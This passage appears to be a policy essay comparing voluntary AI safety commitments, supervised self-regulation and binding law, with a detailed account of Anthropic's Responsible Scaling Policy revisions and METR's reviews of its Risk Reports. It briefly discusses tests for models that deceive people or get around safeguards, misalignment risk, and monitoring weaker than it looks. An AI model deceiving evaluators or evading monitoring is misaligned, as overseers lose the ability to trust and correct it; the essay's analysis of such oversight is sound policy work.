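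The best reply is that governments can start building the capacity to oversee AI before anyone knows which rules will turn out to be right. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from "profound uncertainty" about what transformative AI will be able to do. It also assumes that building this capacity takes years, and concludes that governments cannot wait until such systems exist. A government can hire evaluators, build secure testing facilities and obtain the power to demand information before deciding which test matters most.

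Frazier, who has asked for laws that collect more data, could accept much of this. The remaining dispute is over the power to stop a model. Frazier would intervene at the frontier only against "proven, empirical risks", and supporters of waiting rarely say how much proof they would need. Amodei, whom Frazier had quoted with approval, considered one model's hacking ability enough proof.

### Promises can become drafts of later law

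Anthropic's defence of voluntary action starts with its reason for existing. In a passage Frazier quotes, the company calls its work a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. It hoped to use that position to start the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, in which rivals copy a careful company's practices.

Once several companies have comparable policies, legislators can require the parts they share and be fairly confident that these work in practice. The law changes little for companies that already comply, but it stops them from dropping those practices and makes the remaining companies adopt them. If this works, it also solves the problem of immature tests, because companies have tried the rules out before they become compulsory.

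The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could turn one company's practice into a common standard. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, according to an article in Lawfare.

A voluntary safety practice can spread between companies but weaken as it does. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, and he encouraged other companies to adopt something similar. Seven weeks later, six companies promised in the Joint Commitment that a committee of each board would review internal reports. Whether or not Meta's example prompted this promise, it is weaker than Meta's, because a committee that reviews reports has less power than a board that approves release criteria. Meta's version is also limited, because Zuckerberg controls the company and a controlling shareholder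 can normally replace directors.

Companies have a reason to copy a practice when it brings them more in reputation, recruits and sales than it costs. Publishing a safety framework costs little, while withholding a finished model for three months is very expensive. A race to the top is therefore likely to spread documents and committees much more readily than restraint.

The reasoning also gives small companies little reason to prefer voluntary commitments if they fear a law written for their largest competitors. If the commitments are drafts of later law, the companies with the most staff and the most advanced models write those drafts. Cofone (2026) observes in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for judging AI systems.

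Supporters of the race to the top should want a federal minimum that both companies and states are free to exceed. OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes, would instead write recent and pending state laws into federal law, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and then prevent states from setting their own rules. This would give the whole country the protections that some states already have, but states could no longer try out stricter versions, at least until Congress acted again.

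The theory predicts that safety frameworks will spread from the first company to its rivals and that their contents will later appear in statutes. The number of companies with frameworks is evidence about the first prediction, and the texts of the European, Californian and New York rules are evidence about the second. Neither can show that frameworks make companies act more carefully. The relevant evidence for that is what companies did when a framework stood in the way of a release. Even a clear match between frameworks and laws could also arise because companies volunteered mild rules to head off harsher ones.

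### Delay could cost a country its lead

Zuckerberg made the argument from international competition in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, so he considers even a two-month lead extremely valuable. He therefore argues that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could let foreign models race ahead.

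Zuckerberg wants companies to share training checkpoints with the government instead of going through a fixed review before release. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training. Companies would also lend engineers to the government. Officials could use the unfinished model to find and repair weaknesses in critical computer systems, and the public would get the finished model with almost no delay.

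Zuckerberg also thinks that distributing powerful AI widely makes people safer. If only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, they could probably break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they could all use it to secure their own systems. On this view, the most dangerous companies are those that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A delay would then deprive the public of some protection and the country of its lead.

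The Trump administration has given similar reasons. Liu (2026) writes for the Federation of American Scientists that the administration came into office promising to cut back AI oversight so that American innovation could outpace foreign competitors, and that it rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight. When Trump signed the Joint Commitment, he called it the best way forward because it balanced progress with safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

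Zuckerberg's argument has a large gap as a case for promises over laws. A company that keeps its Seoul promise holds back a dangerous model for just as long as a company that obeys a law with the same threshold, so anyone who accepts his reasoning in full should oppose the Seoul promise as well. A promise causes less delay only if the company can abandon it when a rival comes close, and then it offers no protection when competition is fiercest.

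Delaying a model's release by a month also need not delay its successor by a month, because the developer can continue training the successor while evaluators examine the finished model. Rivals that learn by studying released models, a practice Zuckerberg argues the United States should protect, have to wait as well. The developer loses a month of sales and users, but the country's technical lead need not shrink by a month.

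Zuckerberg concedes that the answer depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are more than a few months ahead, taking more time to deal with new risks "may lead to safer solutions". He also supports export controls on chips, which would lengthen the lead. His concession supports a review period that officials can shorten when foreign rivals are close, which a statute could provide.

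The claim about distribution is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A company can often repair software within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes much longer. Zuckerberg partly recognises this when he asks regulators to approve treatments faster and governments to control dangerous materials. For the models themselves, he proposes that companies keep reducing the risk and change strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That could be too late in biology, because the first harmful example could be a catastrophic engineered pandemic.

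Some people whose main concern is national security want more than voluntary commitments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, accepts voluntary commitments as a start but wants enforceable standards and independent oversight. The administration has wavered. According to the Civitas Institute, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that models might need an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines. The administration then set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models in June 2026.

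*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and describes only Meta as rejecting the premise of review before release. It also finds no reference to external audits in Zuckerberg's essay. Meta nevertheless promised outside evaluation when it signed the Joint Commitment in September.

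### What the Cato Institute finds missing

Londoño, of a libertarian think tank, called the Joint Commitment "in many ways a positive step" but had reservations about it, even though no law enforces the pledge.

Londoño had already questioned the White House in August, after reports that it would not publish its framework for voluntary testing of new models. Companies took part by invitation, only they knew what the evaluators were looking for, and nobody published the results. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Londoño asked how the public would know that the tested models had no major misalignment and that their developers could control them. Londoño also asked whether a company that made a false safety claim and still received government approval would be liable for the damage.

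The same questions apply to the Joint Commitment, since none of its four points, as reported, promises that the public will see what the evaluators and board committees find. Secrecy does more harm to a voluntary scheme than to a legal one. An inspector with legal powers can punish a violation that the public never hears about. Without one, a company that breaks its promise mainly has to fear customers, staff and the press, who can react only to what they know.

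Cato's analysts do not oppose every AI law. According to a Cato Institute statement, Frazier, also a research fellow there, fears that states regulating "out of fear" will burden AI with too much red tape, and wants one national approach. Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, likewise thought a federal law could help consumers and industry if it replaced the different state laws. After the November elections, Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw a chance for a light federal law, because many members of the new Congress want strict rules but the president can veto them.

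The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) finds that the Joint Commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. The companies could address Londoño's concern about secrecy without a new law by publishing their evaluators' findings. They cannot settle liability themselves, because only a court or a legislature can decide whether the government's approval protects a company from a lawsuit.

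## The case for self-regulation under public supervision

In *supervised self-regulation*, an industry body or private auditors write safety standards and check whether companies meet them, under the oversight of a government agency. Supporters hope to combine the companies' expertise with a legal duty to take part. Their usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

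FINRA is a private non-profit organisation. Its members' fees pay for it to write and enforce rules, monitor trading for manipulation and license the people who sell securities, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it by law, so a brokerage firm that dislikes a new rule can't simply leave, whereas a company can leave a voluntary pledge. FINRA can fine or expel a member, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can overturn its penalties and must approve most of its rules.

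### Three designs

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body like FINRA for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* had described a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments license competing private regulators and require companies to buy the services of one of them.

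| | Hassabis's plan | Google's FARO | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The new body | FARO; until it has standards, each company's own safety framework | The government sets the goals, and private regulators decide how to reach them |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry | The industry | Each developer pays the regulator it chooses |
| Who tests? | The body, with federal agencies and the US National Labs | The developer; an audit firm checks its procedures once a year | The private regulator |
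| Who can block a release? | At first nobody; later the body, by failing the model | Nobody explicitly | The private regulator, within powers the government gives it |
| What follows a failure? | At first nothing; later the model stays off the US market | The company plans corrections; Google names no penalty | The developer must fix the problem; a regulator that misses its goals can lose its licence |

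Under Hassabis's plan, benchmark scores would determine which models count as frontier, so startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. A frontier developer would give evaluators a new model up to 30 days before release. The evaluators would test its abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. At first they would write the tests with the companies' help, but later they would keep some tests secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

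All this would be voluntary until the tests had proved "effective and robust". After that, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide whether the tests had met that standard. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) notes that Amodei's proposed agency, by contrast, could block a release from the agency's first day.

Google's plan is milder than the one from the head of its AI laboratory. Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would "attest" to FARO that it had followed its published framework and applied suitable testing standards. Pielemeier and colleagues describe this as certification rather than a government power to block. Membership would at first depend on the computing power used in training, with a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, and later on whether a model gives serious help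 with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For chatbots and other everyday uses, Google mostly wants to adapt existing law. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that treating these uses separately lets Google help define what counts as an AI problem.

Hadfield and Clark leave more to competition. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate and let private regulators compete to find the cheapest way of keeping cars below it. One regulator might inspect software and another monitor cars on the road. Developers would pay for whichever suited them, and the government would check the results and withdraw licences from regulators whose clients had too many accidents.

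In a voluntary variant, developers who choose to be certified by a government-authorised private body are protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. That would settle part of Londoño's question about liability, but it would also remove one of companies' existing reasons to be careful.

### Standards that change without a new statute

Supporters think this arrangement can keep up with AI because Congress would have to act only once. A statute would require frontier developers to join the body and pass its tests, and the body would choose the tests. Hassabis suggests updating them about every three months and dropping any benchmark that has become too easy. Every member would then have to pass the new tests, so no company would gain by refusing them. In the race model, this is a legal minimum that can rise as AI improves. The EU's AI Act already works partly this way,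 with a code of practice that adds detail to the statute's general duties.

Government oversight can use up some of the time that self-regulation saves. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to decide on it, but it can take up to 240. If an AI test were updated every quarter and each version took 240 days to approve, two newer versions would be waiting before the first took effect. The supervising agency would probably have to let new tests take effect immediately and review them afterwards.

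The larger weakness is that no company has to join until Congress, or an agency with existing powers, makes membership compulsory. Hassabis's voluntary phase would let evaluators gain experience, but a company in a hurry could decline to take part, just as it can with the pledges.

### The talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end" and said the heads of other major labs agreed with the general idea, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His essay led Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a shared body, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks were under way before Amodei called for coordination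 in September. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies first wanted federal oversight. In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the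 government did more.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that, as of late September, the three companies planned to launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority, it says, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had discussed well-known candidates to lead it, such as former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them.

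The group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself or who would belong to it, and had not set out any enforcement powers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to do enough. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. In this form, the authority would be much closer to another voluntary commitment than to FINRA.

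Five days after that report, the companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes its text as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. A committee with legal powers over the new authority could supply the missing supervision, but nobody has announced one.

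### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies that judged how safe those securities were. A strict agency risked losing business to a more lenient one. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), which Congress ordered, found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

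This history is most awkward for regulatory markets. The US government recognised a few rating agencies and relied on their ratings in its own rules, for example on what money market funds could buy. In effect, it licensed competing private raters and let the companies being rated choose among them. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would have the government monitor results and withdraw licences from regulators that do badly. That can work for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but it is much less useful for an engineered pandemic, because the first bad result would be the disaster the regulator was supposed to prevent.

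Companies cannot shop around for a more lenient regulator if there is a single body like FINRA, but that body still depends on their fees. FINRA collects fees from roughly 3,000 firms, while a frontier AI body might have six or seven members, each paying a large part of the budget. A compulsory fee would keep a member from threatening to stop paying. Google's audits would lack this protection at first, because each developer would hire its own auditor.

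According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random. There is good experimental evidence for a similar arrangement. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had auditors assigned to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

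An AI standards body could copy all three changes. For the repeat measurements, it could give the same model to a second team of evaluators. But in Gujarat the law already set a limit for pollution. Without a similar limit for AI, two honest teams of evaluators could agree on every result and still not know whether the model was safe to release.

### Audits that check only the procedure

Google's early audits would check whether a company had followed its own framework, and so would reward companies for promising little. Suppose a company promises in its framework that two biologists will spend a week trying to get each new model to help with a weapon. The auditor can confirm that they did, but has no reason to ask whether a week was long enough. Another company that promised a month and managed three weeks would fail the audit, although it had tested its model more thoroughly.

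Google would also let companies respond to the findings with a plan for corrections before the auditor finished the report, and would keep the final report confidential. Confidentiality is sensible because thieves could use a list of unrepaired security holes. But it would also spare a company any damage to its reputation, and Google names no other penalty.

One argument for procedural audits is that companies can start them before anyone has agreed on what a good test looks like. The audits would also catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, which outsiders can rarely see. Google presents them as temporary and says that developers "could be required" to submit their models to deeper audits once FARO has tested and adopted technical standards, but it gives no date for this.

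Better tests would not be enough either. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can find a model's flaws but on their own "can't change companies' behavior." She also wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right outsiders, and a requirement that companies fix the flaws evaluators find. Hassabis's plan would meet much of this demand once passing the tests became compulsory.

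### Antitrust law

A shared standards body would run the same antitrust risk as any other joint decision by rivals to hold back products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers who sued four AI companies in September based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026)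 called the request a ruse.

Much of a standards body's work may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about safety cooperation between AI companies for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, and one thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Miller likewise argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

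An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than a shared test. One of the Chamber's experts cited a case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A statute that gave an agency similar power over an AI standards body might also protect the body's decisions from antitrust law, but a purely private body would not have that protection.

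### Competitors outside the country

Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, so a Chinese company would eventually have to pass them to release a model in the United States. This would give the body some power over foreign developers that want American customers. It would have much less power over a company that publishes its model's weights on a foreign website, where Americans can download them, and none over a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for itself.

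Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified, in return for similar treatment of their own models. Those governments would first have to trust a body that American companies pay for. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies test one another's models, much as American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Rubio-Licht expects that it will be hard to get Chinese laboratories to cooperate.

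How much this matters depends on what the body asks of its members. With a 30-day review, they would lose little of their lead over foreign rivals. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. Members could lose far more of their lead in a slowdown, because a foreign laboratory with few American customers could continue without slowing down.

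## How companies rewrote their own commitments

Supporters of voluntary commitments tend to think a company that rewrites a safety promise is learning from experience, while supporters of binding rules think competition has pushed it to weaken the promise. Supporters of supervised self-regulation accept that standards must change, but want someone outside the company to approve the changes.

The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company has published in nine versions since September 2023. Three questions help to decide whether a revision reflects learning or erosion under competition:

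1. Did the change loosen the promise or tighten it?
2. Did it come well before the rule restricted the company, or around the time the rule began to?
3. What reason did the company give?

If a company revises its commitments because of what it has learned, it will probably tighten some rules and loosen others, including rules that are easy to follow. If it revises them because of competition, the changes will probably loosen the policy in most cases and mainly affect rules that are about to become hard to follow.

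### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. ASL-3, for example, mainly guarded against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it understood the risks better. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

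Version 2.0 (October 2024) retained this promise. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Because the promise covered training, Anthropic could not avoid it by building a dangerous model and using it only internally.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy also loosened several testing rules. Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because rushed tests were less thorough. In one area, its tests had not been designed to show the required safety margin, which was equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict so precisely what a larger model could do.

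Both changes look bad because the company made them after falling short of the rule, but a three-day delay in testing gives a company almost no advantage over its rivals, and a margin that nobody can measure offers no protection. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, and this later became the most important threshold in the policy.

The revisions of 2025 are harder to judge. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May, it narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop by excluding all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state.

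Anthropic argued that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. That is plausible, but an employee who leaked the weights online would do the same. The timing is also suspicious, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that month, and the rule about insiders had been little burden while no model needed ASL-3.

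### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's commitments for itself and its recommendations for the industry are similar for dangers that already exist. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry.

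Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are much further apart for AI that can do the work of top research teams. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither the best-resourced governments nor the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, could steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, check its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. A company could complete everything in this plan, find that its safeguards were still inadequate, and continue training.

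Version 3.0 also introduced three ways for outsiders to follow what the company does.

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade itself on them openly. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways round its weapons safeguards, and for that method to work at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is a real improvement in testing, although Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result.

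Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* that describes what its models can do, how its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

In an *external review*, independent experts read a nearly complete version of a Risk Report and publish their opinion. Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a report meets both conditions.

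### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy contains what is left of the promise to delay. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
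| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

This list omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful competitors, so it would have no duty to delay. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the race model, an unregulated leader behaves similarly, taking only as many precautions as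 its lead allows.

If Anthropic judges in a Risk Report that AI is creating a high risk across the industry, it can still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish how its models' abilities and its safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must both approve the report. These checks are useful because the argument is dangerous. Every company in a race can say that its own contribution is small, even when all of them could together cause a disaster.

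### The arguments over the rewrite

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most dangerous models. As an example of the last problem, it cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" without government help.

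The testing problem is clearest in biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

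The difficulty of telling whether a model is over the line is a good reason to change how a company measures danger, but a poor reason to drop a pause. A company that is unsure can treat the model as if it were over the line, as Anthropic says it did with ASL-3. The other two reasons explain the change better. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time it reached the higher levels. Governments had not done so, and the company feared that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The lessons behind the change were mostly about governments and rivals, which is what critics mean by erosion under competition.

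Anthropic could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so weakly that it could easily comply. The company rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly dropping a commitment is better for the public than quietly weakening it, because everyone can see which promise is gone.

Holden Karnofsky, writing personally and not for Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise had never been as firm as people thought. The company could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast".

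This defence describes the text fairly, but it raises a problem for voluntary commitments in general, because people who joined the company or defended self-regulation because of the RSP may have relied on the headline commitment and missed the exception. GovAI's reading partly supports both accounts, because the earlier versions did contain a commitment to pause, but Anthropic was able to remove it through an ordinary revision.

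*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the rewrite among the company's failures. Calvin objected that version 3.0 of the RSP abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also said that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to satisfy laws such as California's, is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If courts treat only the Frontier Compliance Framework as the legally required framework, Anthropic could break promises that appear only in the RSP without violating the law.

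According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility and pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as adopting strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were real but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of those decisions.

Anthropic has shown restraint since it dropped the duty to pause. In November 2026 it said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei also wrote that if the company came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That statement may reassure people who trust his judgement, but it names no threshold or safeguard, so outsiders cannot check it as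 they could an if-then commitment.

### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy twice in April 2026 and again in May and July. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, was still current on 2 December. No legislature moves this fast, so companies can indeed update their promises more quickly than lawmakers can change laws.

Some of the changes tightened the policy. A change in late April requires the Trust to approve the choice of external reviewers and lets it demand a review itself. The July revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see the complete report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

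In May, the company rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Now damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the rule stricter. But the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is probably harder than giving significant help. The new threshold could therefore be easier or harder for a particular model to meet, depending on which change matters more.

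The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In February, a model met it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large, because researchers can work twice as fast without AI improving twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, AI normally improves as much in a year as it would from a ninefold increase in effective scale. Two years of such progress equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and to meet the threshold, AI would have to produce roughly that much in one year.

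The July revision added that AI does not meet this test if it only keeps progress steady. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it at that speed, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. This doubling does not count toward the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. Still, both changes ruled out interpretations under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner.

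Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold anyway. In a 10 November filing to investors, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and "on what we expect from future models". The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold. If Anthropic had wanted to use the narrower definition to avoid an embarrassing admission, it could have waited for at least one more model, so the announcement is evidence of good faith.

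Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model beyond this threshold without adequate safeguards. Now it must publish a plan and a report, and has to delay only in the situations listed in the appendix. Anthropic may soon have a highly capable model, but with rivals only months behind, it would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon too.

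### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has tested the new system by reviewing both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The first report concluded that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

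In the second report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog about security. The old policy did not require regular reports like this, and the public might never have heard of the gap without one.

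METR examined the estimate of misalignment risk in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that were left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

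This agreement is worrying because the main reason to think the models are safe disappears as they improve. A review that found good safeguards would still be useful after the next release.

The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. In a full external review under the RSP, experts can publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic did not have to meet that standard in October because it had not yet concluded that any model was highly capable.

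METR had much better access for its next review, in November, which covered automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had narrowed its definition of automated research only a week before 15 July.

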